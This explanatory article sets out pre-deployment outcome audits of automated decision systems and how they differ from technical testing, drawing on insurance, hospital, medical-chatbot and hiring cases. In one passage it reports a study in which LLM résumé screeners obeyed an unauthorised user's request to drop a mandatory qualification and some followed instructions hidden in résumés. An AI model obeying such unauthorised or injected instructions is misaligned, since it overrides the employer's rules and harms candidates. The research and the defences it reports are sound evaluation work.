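# Outcome audits of AI systems before deployment: what they must model, who performs them, and how they differ from technical testing

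## What is an outcome audit?

An outcome audit is an assessment of how an automated decision system is likely to affect people, carried out before deployment by someone who did not build the system. Such systems help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a tenancy, which insurance claims are paid and which shifts a worker gets. Developers routinely test the software for accuracy and security, but those tests do not show what happens to applicants, claimants and employees once staff act on its output.

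A disputed insurance tool shows the difference. nH Predict, made by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the health-services company Optum, projects what care patients need after a hospital stay. In 2023, the families of two dead patients sued the tool's owner, UnitedHealth Group. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older people. The families allege that the tool overrode physicians and led to premature denials of nursing-facility care, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* also reports allegations that plaintiffs had to pay up to $70,000 themselves for continuing care and that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who did not follow the model. UnitedHealth calls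 the allegations unfounded and says, in a statement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, that medical directors, not AI, make its coverage decisions.

Suppose someone had examined nH Predict before its first use. An engineer could have compared its projections with the records of past patients and reported the average error, which would show whether the software works as specified. What will happen to claimants if the insurer uses it is a separate question, and the average error does not settle it. A projection that is right on average is still too short for some patients. Whether those patients lose care depends on whether a reviewer may depart from the number, whether the family can pay in the meantime, and whether anyone appeals. (Very few patients do, the plaintiffs claim.)

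### The basic terms

An automated decision system is software that makes or materially shapes a decision about a person. Official definitions can be much wider. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, quote one from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that covers any computational process that helps to determine outcomes, inform policy or collect data. The narrower definition suits an outcome audit because the auditor needs a decision with traceable effects. It would cover nH Predict even if doctors make every coverage decision, as UnitedHealth says, provided that the software's projections materially shape those decisions. Only a look at how staff work can show whether they do.

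The developer builds the system and the deployer uses it to make decisions about people. In the nH Predict case, UnitedHealth Group owns both, but a deployer often buys the software from another company and knows little about how it works.

A test measures a system's own behaviour against a specification or benchmark. "Assessment" is a looser word for any structured judgement about a system, including one that the developer writes about its own product. Under the definition in *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), an assessment is an audit only if the assessors are independent, examine an identified target, evaluate it against stated expectations, and do so to hold someone accountable. Later work uses this definition, including *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of the software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence.

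### The definition, part by part

An outcome audit is a structured examination of how using an AI system is likely to affect people, compared with not using it. The auditor is someone other than the team that built the system.

According to Birhane and colleagues, an auditor may work for the company that builds the system, provided that the audit team or the audit process is separate from the system's engineering. Later sections discuss whether this limited separation is enough and who else might perform audits.

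The auditor examines a named system in a named use, because the same software can have different effects when different people use it. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, describe a dispute over Amazon's face-recognition product. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had ignored its recommended confidence threshold of 99% for public-safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the default setting, 80%, and that police were likely to do the same. Both sides described the product accurately, so an auditor who wants to know what happens to people has to determine which setting a particular police force will use.

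Effects on people include effects on staff, such as the alleged dismissals at UnitedHealth, and effects that occur after the software produces its output. Research on hiring shows how much a study can miss by stopping early. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in employment, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The rest stopped at the invitation to interview and used it as a proxy for the final outcome, although substantial further discrimination took place after the invitation.

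An outcome audit also needs a baseline, which is what would happen to the same people without the system. A tool that wrongly rejects one claim in ten is better than human reviewers who wrongly reject one in five, but far worse than reviewers who wrongly reject one in fifty. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* makes this point about recruitment, where older methods such as cognitive ability tests can also produce large racial disparities. Let Y₁ be what happens to a person if the deployer uses the system, and Y₀ what happens if it does not. The auditor wants to know the difference Y₁ − Y₀, both on average and for the groups who might fare worse than average.

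Finally, an outcome audit takes place before deployment. Birhane and colleagues distinguish audits *ex ante* (before deployment), *in media res* (during repeated redesign and restricted release) and *ex post* (after widespread adoption). An outcome audit is *ex ante*, though it may draw on a small pilot as long as nobody has yet decided whether to use the system more widely.

### A term without a settled meaning

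"Outcome audit" is not an established legal or technical term, and no law, bill or policy paper appears to define it. The usual typologies also omit it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists ethical, legal and technical audits, and adds empirical and data audits from another review. *Auditing of AI* (2024) distinguishes a narrow conception of auditing from a broad one that includes the developer's processes and quality management. An outcome audit does not fit easily into that scheme, because claimants can get a bad result even when the development process was orderly and the model behaves well.

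The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2023 US bill that did not become law, would have required what is in substance an outcome audit, which it called an impact assessment. Companies would have had to compare a proposed system with the decision process it replaced and document the system's harms and benefits.

Even the broader term "algorithmic audit" remains ill-defined, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, so a company can commission a weak audit and claim credit for it. A deployer that advertises an "outcome audit" therefore promises nothing specific until it states who did the audit, which use of the system they examined and what they compared that use with.

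### Where the idea comes from

The word "audit" came to this field largely from the study of discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues trace the practice to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers surveyed their own communities to document racial discrimination that statutes did not yet forbid. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which testers went through the real process of looking for a home, and the results influenced federal policy. Researchers later turned to correspondence studies, in which they send employers fictitious résumés that differ only in some signal, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race, and count the replies.

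*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the audit method to online platforms. It opens with an example that predates the web, American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE. The system worked by any engineering standard, cutting the time for a booking from as much as three hours to a few minutes, but it also listed American's flights ahead of better ones. The airline's president told Congress that the company had built SABRE to gain this advantage. After travel agents and competitors noticed the pattern, US regulators forced disclosure of the ranking criteria in 1984.

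Sandvig and colleagues described five designs for an algorithm audit: reading the code, surveying users, sending automated queries, creating fake accounts, and recruiting people as testers. All but the first need a platform that is already running, and the field developed around such systems. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of public-facing systems, most of them concerned with discrimination or with distortion, for example in search results. He left out nine papers about how people experience or perceive an algorithm, which he classed as human rather than machine behaviour. That exclusion was sensible for his review, but an outcome audit is largely about human behaviour, because claimants' losses depend on what people do with the output.

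The move to auditing systems before launch came from inside the industry. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at Google, sets out an audit that a company's own staff would run during development. The auditors first review the system's intended use and likely social impact. They then map the people involved and the ways the system could fail, collect the documentation, test the system, and judge the results against the company's declared principles. One of the paper's two hypothetical examples is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could leave a child dead, so the audit might lead the company to cancel the project.

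Raji and colleagues also draw a comparison from environmental studies, to a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings. Their framework comes close to an outcome audit, but it has an important gap because it judges a system by the company's own principles, which the system can satisfy while leaving people worse off than they were under the procedure it replaced.

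Outcome audits also developed from impact assessment, which comes from environmental and data-protection law. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since April 2020, requires the officials responsible for a federal programme to complete an online questionnaire about the stakes of the decisions, the vulnerability of the people affected and the technology. The answers determine a risk level, which triggers further duties. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, describes the scheme and notes that nobody had yet published a case study of its use.

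Recent audits have expanded from the model to the whole decision process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) follows a public employment agency's recruitment pipeline from end to end, using operational data collected over time, which exist only for a system already in use.

### Its place among other inquiries

Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK sort existing practice into four approaches. The table sets the outcome audit beside them.

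| Approach | Usual timing | Usual performer | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | After deployment | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | Bias in a system's results |
| Regulatory inspection | After deployment | Regulators, audit professionals | Compliance with rules or norms |
| Algorithmic risk assessment | Before deployment | Those who create or commission the system | Possible effects on society |
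| Algorithmic impact evaluation | After deployment | Researchers, policymakers | Effects on a population |
| Outcome audit | Before deployment | Someone separate from the builders | Likely effects on people, against a baseline |

An outcome audit takes place before deployment, like a risk assessment, but examines a system's effects, like an impact evaluation. This combination is unusual because insiders, who can see a system before launch, have typically done the risk assessments, while outsiders, who can measure effects only after launch, have done the impact evaluations.

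A second way of sorting inquiries comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties organisation. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, arranges them by breadth on a spectrum with four zones:

- **Exploratory** work looks for harms without a fixed list. In one hospital, developers and social scientists studied the introduction of an AI tool in this open-ended way and discovered how much depended on nurses, who interpreted and passed on its recommendations.
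- **Structured** work follows a set taxonomy, as when an assessor compares a system's likely harms with the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
- **Focused** work examines one kind of harm in depth and by several methods. Bogen's examples include Virginia Eubanks's ethnography of predictive models in poor American communities.
- **Specific** work applies a defined metric or requirement, such as the rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should reach 80% of another's.

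Most of an outcome audit is focused work, since it concerns a known decision and the people subject to it. The auditor must explore first, though, or they will measure whatever harm came to mind and might never think to ask about disciplined employees. The audit must also go on to produce figures, because a deployer choosing between two procedures needs something to compare. Bogen warns that jumping too early to specific metrics can obscure important concerns, but concedes that broad inquiries give an organisation great latitude to skirt awkward topics. She treats independence as separate from breadth, so a narrow test can be highly independent and a broad exploration can be entirely in-house.

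### Why before deployment, and what makes it hard

Raji and colleagues observe that external audits tend to come after a system has hurt people. Correction at that stage is unreliable. Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits led to the accountability their authors sought. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024) notes that developers do not necessarily respond to an audit by reducing harm, withdrawing the product or offering redress. UK government research reports the same weakness and lists the period before a system goes live as one suitable time for an audit.

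The courts are slower still. The nH Predict plaintiffs filed their complaint in November 2023. The US District Court, District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents in March 2026. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the parties were still disputing in August which defences the company may raise. If the plaintiffs are right, a judgment can return their money but not the weeks of nursing care that patients missed.

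Before launch, the deployer can also move a threshold, add a human review or abandon the project at modest cost, because it has not yet retrained its staff or dismantled the old procedure. While the old procedure is still in use, it also provides evidence about the baseline. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK note that evaluators who arrive later may lack evidence about the population before the system was introduced, particularly in the private sector.

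Before deployment, an auditor can observe Y₀, the results of the existing procedure, but not Y₁, the results with the system in use. The auditor cannot determine Y₁ from the software alone, since it also depends on how people respond. Vecchione and colleagues cite research in which judges followed the recommendations of risk-assessment tools inconsistently, which could skew outcomes further by race and age. Bogen doubts how much any early test can show, because measurements of a model often have only a tenuous relationship with its later effects, and she advises assessors to study systems in their actual context of use as well. An auditor can improve the estimate of Y₁ with past records, silent trials (in which the system runs on live cases and nobody acts on its output) or pilots, but the result remains a forecast.

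A wrong forecast with an auditor's name on it may do more damage than no forecast, because it gives the deployer a reason to proceed. The best protection is to make predictions that later measurement could contradict, such as "Successful appeals will not rise above this year's rate", rather than claims nobody can check, such as "The system is fair". However, if as few patients appeal as the nH Predict plaintiffs claim, the count of successful appeals will miss most of the wrongful denials.

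## How does it differ from technical testing?

Technical testing usually covers only the early steps between software's output and its effect on a person. A care programme at a large US academic hospital shows all the steps. It offered people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments, and a commercial algorithm helped to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had rare access to the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and data on the patients' later health.

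### From output to outcome

In that programme, the chain ran as follows:

1. Output: the algorithm turned a year of a patient's insurance claims into a risk score.
2. Recommendation: the hospital applied cut-offs to the score. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and it asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.
3. Decision: the doctor enrolled the patient or did not. In other systems a rule makes the decision and nobody reviews it.
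4. Effect: the patient received the extra care or went without it.
5. Later effects: the patient's health and use of hospitals changed, which in turn produced the claims behind the next score.

A technical tester measures the system's output and, if the test includes the cut-offs, its recommendation. The tester doesn't measure the decision or what follows it, which depend on doctors, patients and budgets. An accuracy test also takes the input as given, even though a claims record can omit an illness and a chatbot's user can forget to mention a symptom.

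Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that many existing evaluation tools concentrate on technical stages such as statistical modelling and neglect others, such as deciding whether the system is worth building. An evaluation that covers "outcomes" may still be mainly technical. In the framework that Kim and colleagues propose, assessors interview users and affected communities, but they examine "outcomes" through data, models and experimental results, most of which exist before anyone has used the system to make a decision about a person.

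### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

The hospital's algorithm would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's costs for the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, and measured their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

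But the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and cost was only a proxy for need. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year to treat than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, a gap that Obermeyer and colleagues link to barriers to care and to patients' experience of the health system. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were. In records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, Black patients at the 97th percentile of risk had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients at the same percentile.

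To see how much the gap mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) aptly describes the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing". It attributes this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but Obermeyer and colleagues tested that change separately and found a smaller effect. When they trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted cost and 26.7% under one that predicted active chronic conditions.

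Doctors did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, against a simulated 18.3% if enrolment had depended on the score alone. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised their share to 26.9%. A deployer that cites human review as a safeguard is making a claim about the decision step, and in this hospital, review raised Black patients' share of enrolment by about one percentage point.

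The manufacturer confirmed the result on its own data from 3.7 million patients, and a new target that combined health with cost reduced its measure of the bias by 84%. The study counts who entered the programme but doesn't measure how much they benefited. It assumes, as the hospital did, that the sickest patients would benefit most.

Someone with past claims and health records could have made the same comparison before launch and found the fault without any special technique. But they would first have had to ask what the hospital wanted the score for, and a tester working from the specification "predict cost" has no reason to ask that.

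### Correct answers that people did not use

Some of the best measurements of how people get from a system's output to a decision come from studies of medical chatbots. Most of these chatbots fall outside the definition of an automated decision system because they advise people rather than decide about them, but the same difficulty arises wherever a person has to act on software's output.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions they might have and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all large language models (LLMs), or to join a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home,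 mostly internet searches.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. A test of the models alone could not have revealed this, because it has no control group.

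In the transcripts, users often left out relevant information. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also reacted to small differences in wording. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants who were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. GPT-4o correctly advised immediate medical attention for the one who wrote of "the worst headache ever", but suggested rest in a dark room for the one who wrote of a "terrible headache".

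The second loss came after the model answered. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. These figures imply that in at least three in ten conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition and the participant listed none.

A little arithmetic shows why a better test score might not help much. Let *a* be the share of cases that the model gets right by itself, *c* the share of those in which the user also ends up with a right answer, and *w* the share of the remaining cases in which the user succeeds anyway. The share of users who succeed is then

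*ac* + (1 − *a*)*w*.

Technical testing measures *a*. Since *a* was 0.949 and the total was below 0.345, *c* was at most about 0.36. If people used a flawless model (*a* = 1) in the same way, the total would rise by less than two percentage points, so nearly all the room for improvement is in *c*.

The researchers tested whether two common methods could have predicted the failure without human participants. First, they gave the models 236 questions from a medical exam benchmark, matched to the conditions in the scenarios. Models that scored above 80% on these questions sometimes had users who scored below 20% in the scenarios. The researchers then used LLMs to play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

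The models in this experiment are now old, since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) says that the company has since phased out the model they tested and that its current models are significantly better at health questions. In the same article, Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates AI, adds that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. Newer models may well get more information out of users, for example by asking better questions. But the tests of 2026 models discussed below did not include human users, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with current models. The 34.5% is therefore a poor forecast for a product launched today, and a high score for the model alone cannot replace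 a new measurement with users.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes a related criticism, that evaluators usually start after someone has put the medical problem into words. Doctors do much of their work before that point. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 cases.

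### The same kind of tool in different settings

Suppose three schools adopt the same AI tutor for mathematics. At the first, a teacher leads the sessions and steps in when pupils misunderstand something. At the second, pupils can use the tutor at home, but few do. At the third, pupils let the tutor do their homework and learn less than they would have by working through the exercises themselves.

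A model's benchmark score would be the same at each of these schools, because it measures only the model and doesn't depend on whether a teacher leads the lesson or nobody logs in. At the third school, the answers that did the damage would even count as successes on a benchmark. A weak score might suggest a small benefit, but no score can show that pupils would do better without the tool. To predict that, an evaluator needs a baseline and some knowledge of how pupils will use the tool.

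### When a test result stops applying

A test result can also stop being valid because the deployer changes something around the model. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) examined this problem in hiring by testing four LLMs as résumé screeners on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They started with a baseline résumé that met every requirement of a job, then made versions that lacked required qualifications or had extra ones, so they knew which résumé should do better.

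The result depended on whether the researchers asked for a score or a yes-or-no answer. For a software engineering job, the model MiniMax-M3 gave the fully qualified résumé an average score of 72.0 out of 100. After the researchers removed three required qualifications, the average fell to 59.5. When they asked the same model for a yes or no, it shortlisted both versions every time. An employer that had tested the scores and then switched to yes-or-no answers would no longer have been able to tell the two résumés apart.

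Screening rules matter just as much. The cut-off that best matched each model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73. The résumé with three missing qualifications passes on its average score at 53, the best match for MiniMax-M3, while even the fully qualified résumé fails at 73, the best match for two of the other models. When shown résumés in pairs, all four models picked the stronger candidate more often if it came second.

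Permissions produced the largest changes. The researchers had an unauthorised user ask the screener to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate. With only the hiring rule in the prompt, the models complied 65% of the time. Stating in the prompt who may change the rules reduced this to 6%, and marking the user's text as a request brought it down to about 1%. Someone who later shortened the prompt could remove that protection without changing the model. Other protections could be lost by switching models. Marking résumé text as untrusted made MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro much less likely to obey instructions hidden in it, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow them.

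Roy and colleagues conclude that readiness is specific to a configuration, and that changing the model, prompt, interface, screening rules or permissions can alter the behaviour that an earlier decision to deploy relied on. Such changes can also affect an outcome audit, because its forecast starts from the same outputs. The auditor should therefore record the configuration and state which changes would require a new audit.

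The study goes further than most technical tests, but it stops at the recommendation and doesn't examine how recruiters use the assessments or who gets hired.

### What technical testing does better

Outcome auditors still need the results of technical testing. Error rates at the intended cut-off show how many wrong recommendations staff will have to catch. Robustness tests show which inputs make the errors worse, and security tests show whether an applicant or an employee can manipulate the result. If a system fails these tests badly, an outcome audit may not be worth doing.

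Some failures show only in controlled tests. An employer who sees each pair of résumés in one order would never notice that reversing the order changes the winner. A pilot with honest applicants includes no résumés with hidden instructions, so it can't test how the system handles them. Bean and colleagues used invented cases because it would be unethical to send people with real emergencies home to find out what happens.

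A test of ChatGPT Health, the consumer service OpenAI launched in January 2026, illustrates the method's strengths and limits. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 written cases under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 interactions. According to Digital Health Insights, it recommended too little urgency in 52% of the cases doctors had judged to be emergencies. Its explanations identified dangerous findings, but its final advice was to see a doctor within a day or two. The researchers could also vary one detail at a time. When a relative or friend played down the symptoms, recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. A trial with real users would need far more people to isolate such an effect.

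Other researchers could then rerun the cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports results for six frontier models on the same material in several formats. Overall accuracy varied little, from 78.7% to 84.4%, but the share of emergencies that the models under-triaged ranged from 16.7% to 50%. These percentages, like the original 52%, are fragile because they come from only four unambiguous emergency cases. Researchers discovered this within months by repeating the test, but nobody can rerun a hospital's first year with a new system.

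Technical tests are also usually cheaper, though the difference can be smaller than it seems. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, before the cost of staff, doctors and software. The larger difference was time. Data collection took almost eight weeks, and a developer that releases a new model every few months would have to repeat it for each one, whereas it can rerun an automated test overnight.

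The table compares the two kinds of inquiry.

| | Technical testing | Outcome audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the system perform as specified? | What will its use do to people, compared with not using it? |
| Object | The model, or the software as configured | The configured software, the people who use it or are subject to it, and the procedure it would replace |
| Evidence | Benchmarks, labelled records, controlled variations, simulated attacks | Test results, past decisions and their consequences, observation of staff, silent trials, pilots |
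| Expertise | Machine learning, statistics, security | The same, plus causal inference, interviewing and knowledge of the field, such as nursing care or recruitment |
| Typical failure | A sound result for the wrong target or an outdated configuration | A forecast that misjudges how people will respond |

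## What must the audit model?

To forecast how a system will affect people, an auditor needs a model of the whole decision process. This is a written account, with numbers where possible, of who decides what, how often they get it wrong and what happens afterwards. The software is only one part of the model, and several other parts are choices people made before the developer wrote any code.

### The objective, the alternatives and the baseline

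The auditor starts with the objective. What does the deployer want to achieve, what does the software predict as a proxy for it, and who chose both? In the US care programme, the choice of cost as a proxy for need did the damage even though the software predicted cost well. Ragnedda and Ruiu start from that case in their proposal of August 2026 to add a "power test" to AI audits. The auditor would have to answer four questions:

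- Who defined the problem? The auditor names whoever chose the objective and the proxies, and records which alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation.
- Who controls the system? The answer covers ownership of the data, model and computing infrastructure, and whether the deployer could change supplier or shut the system down without losing essential services.
- Who receives the benefits and who bears the errors? Errors include costs that the deployer shifts to other people, such as paperwork and delay.
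- Who can contest a decision? The auditor checks that people can obtain the relevant information, challenge the data, reach a responsible human and get a remedy in time.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want to prevent what they call "bias laundering", in which an institution turns a political choice about what to predict into a technical target, and an audit that checks only the target makes that choice seem more authoritative. Their questions have no pass marks, so an auditor still needs measurements to answer the last two.

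The alternatives include not automating at all. *Understanding AI at work*, by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research organisation, describes a fictional clothing retailer called Brill that buys a system to manage its staff because its competitors have one. Brill doesn't check whether such tools raise productivity more than other changes would. An auditor would make Brill write down the other options, such as better training, a simple written rule or a narrower use of the same software. An example of narrower use is an insurer letting a tool approve claims but never deny them.

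The choice of baseline can determine an audit's result. If a deployer closes a service to make way for an AI tool, the baseline should include that service. In May 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association closed a helpline that nearly 70,000 people had used the year before, laid off five paid employees and offered a chatbot called Tessa instead. It withdrew Tessa the same month, after users posted screenshots of harmful diet advice. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East from Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), includes this case. Even a flawed chatbot might seem an improvement on no service, but it would have to be much better to improve on trained staff. The association said that the helpline could not cope with demand, so the fairest baseline was probably an overstretched helpline, including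 the callers it failed to reach.

### The people, the decision rule and the staff

An AI system usually affects more people than appear in its data. In 2020, ORCAA audited hiring assessments for HireVue, whose software scored candidates' recorded interview answers and their performance in games. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) raises a concern about candidates who cannot or will not take such an assessment. They have no scores, so a comparison of scores misses them. HireVue found suggestive evidence that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment after starting it, but it could not tell from its data who gave up before starting.

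The audit must model the decision rule, which determines what happens to a candidate with a given score. In the case that ORCAA examined, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest. Raising the lower cut-off would reject more people without human review. Smaller rules matter too. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little to score, and it did so more often for some ethnic groups, largely because of very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue then let the algorithm score short answers, which closed the gap in how often each group went to a human. ORCAA does not report whether those candidates got more interviews as a result.

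How staff will use the output depends on what their employer rewards and permits. IFOW suggests asking when staff should follow a recommendation, what they should do if they disagree, and whether they understand which variables produced it. Brill tells its staff to always follow the recommendations and to take complaints to a manager. An auditor modelling Brill should therefore assume that almost nobody will override the software, even if a policy document prominently mentions human oversight. At other employers, the auditor must estimate what share of wrong recommendations staff will catch in the time they have for each case.

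### Errors, severity and correction

An insurer's system can deny a valid claim, which harms the claimant, or pay an invalid one, which costs the insurer money that it may recover through premiums. A single accuracy figure combines these errors, so the audit must model the rate of each separately.

The audit must also model the size of each harm and how long people have before it becomes permanent. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate, which runs a diploma programme for secondary schools, cancelled its exams and used an algorithm to assign grades. Some students reportedly lost scholarships or university offers after unexpectedly low results (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021, *Algorithms and Economic Justice*). Raising a grade in October does not restore a university place given to someone else in August. For each harm, the auditor should compare how long correction takes with how long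 people have before the damage is permanent.

An audit can easily overestimate how many wrongful decisions appeals will correct. The share corrected is the share that people appeal multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed. In Medicare Advantage, a form of US health insurance, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denied requests for prior authorisation (the insurer's approval before treatment) in 2024, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the research organisation KFF. Appeals therefore reversed about 9% of denials at least partly, even though an insurer could cite the 80.7% as proof that its appeals process works.

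The share is far smaller in plans sold on the federal HealthCare.gov marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports about 85 million denied in-network claims and about 263,000 internal appeals. Insurers rejected 66% of the appeals, so they reversed about one denial per thousand. Many people do not know their rights. In a 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers thought they could take an appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

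Neither figure measures how often wrongful denials are corrected, because many denials are justified. To estimate that rate, an auditor has to re-examine a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody appealed. National averages are a poor substitute because insurers differ widely. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) shows that in 2025, the share of appealed Medicare Advantage denials that were overturned ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene.

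### Costs, gains and effects that build up

A system can cut a deployer's administrative costs by moving work to other people. Ragnedda and Ruiu give the examples of investigation, documentation and appeals, and want auditors to count these as part of the system's performance. A simple ledger with a line for each party is enough. It should include real gains, such as faster payment for most claimants, as well as transfers. If an insurer wrongly keeps $1,500, the ledger should show a loss of that amount for the claimant and an equal gain for the insurer.

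Other effects appear only over months or years. IFOW describes a "human data cycle" in which an employer measures work, sets standards from the measurements and then rewards or penalises workers according to those standards. If workers skip breaks to meet a target, the employer can use the next round of data to justify a higher one. Staff who stop making decisions themselves may also get worse at spotting the software's mistakes, so an override rate measured in the first month can overstate how often staff will correct the software in the third year.

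Effects can also build up across a market. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority warns in *Algorithms* (2021) that harm will be greater where most firms use the same algorithm. Suppose three insurers each wrongly reject 5% of applicants. If their errors are independent, all three wrongly reject about one applicant in 8,000. If they use the same model and data, all three can wrongly reject as many as one in 20, leaving those applicants with no other insurer to try.

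### Harms to consumers and workers

Catalogues of harm can help an auditor to avoid omissions. Ezzell (2025), in *Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI*, sorts harms by consequence, into loss of opportunity, economic loss, social detriment, and loss of liberty or life. Slaughter and her colleagues sort them by cause, such as faulty inputs or inadequate testing. Consequences are what an auditor has to count, and causes suggest where to look for them. For consumers, the main harms and one possible indicator of each are:

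| Harm to consumers | Measurable indicator |
|---|---|
| Wrongful denial | Valid claims or applications still refused after 90 days, per 1,000 |
| Higher or personalised prices | Difference in the price paid by customers who buy the same product and cost the same to serve |
| Manipulation | Change in what people choose, and later cancel or regret, compared with a neutral display |
| Loss of privacy | Items of personal data collected that the decision does not need, and number of organisations that receive them |
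| Time spent on appeals | Median hours of effort and days of waiting per appeal, including appeals that people abandon |

The price indicator measures what people pay because list prices can mislead. The CMA notes that showing expensive products first to some customers can have the same effect as charging them more and is harder to detect. It also reports that Uber found people more willing to accept "surge" prices when their phone battery was nearly empty. Personalised prices can help some customers, because a firm may offer a discount to people who would not buy at the standard price. The auditor should therefore report who pays less as well as who pays more.

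Workers face a different set of harms:

| Harm to workers | Measurable indicator |
|---|---|
| Lost jobs or hours | Change in posts and in paid hours per worker, compared with similar sites |
| Pay set by algorithm | Hourly earnings after expenses and unpaid waiting, and the gap between people doing the same work |
| Unsafe pace | Injuries per 100 full-time workers, and missed breaks per shift |
| Surveillance | Hours of monitoring per shift, and types of data collected that have nothing to do with the task |
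| Deskilling | Share of cases that staff can decide correctly without the tool |
| Dismissal without recourse | Share of dismissals that nobody with the power to reverse them reviewed beforehand |

An employer's productivity records will not contain all of this. In one of IFOW's illustrations, a delivery driver eats and takes toilet breaks in his van to keep up with a route set by software, and his record shows only on-time deliveries. In another, software flags a cashier who scans slowly because she chats with lonely customers, even though the store's repeat business is rising. An auditor would learn about either situation only by talking to the workers. *The New Frontier*, a report by a British parliamentary group, links pervasive monitoring and target-setting to marked harm to mental and physical wellbeing.

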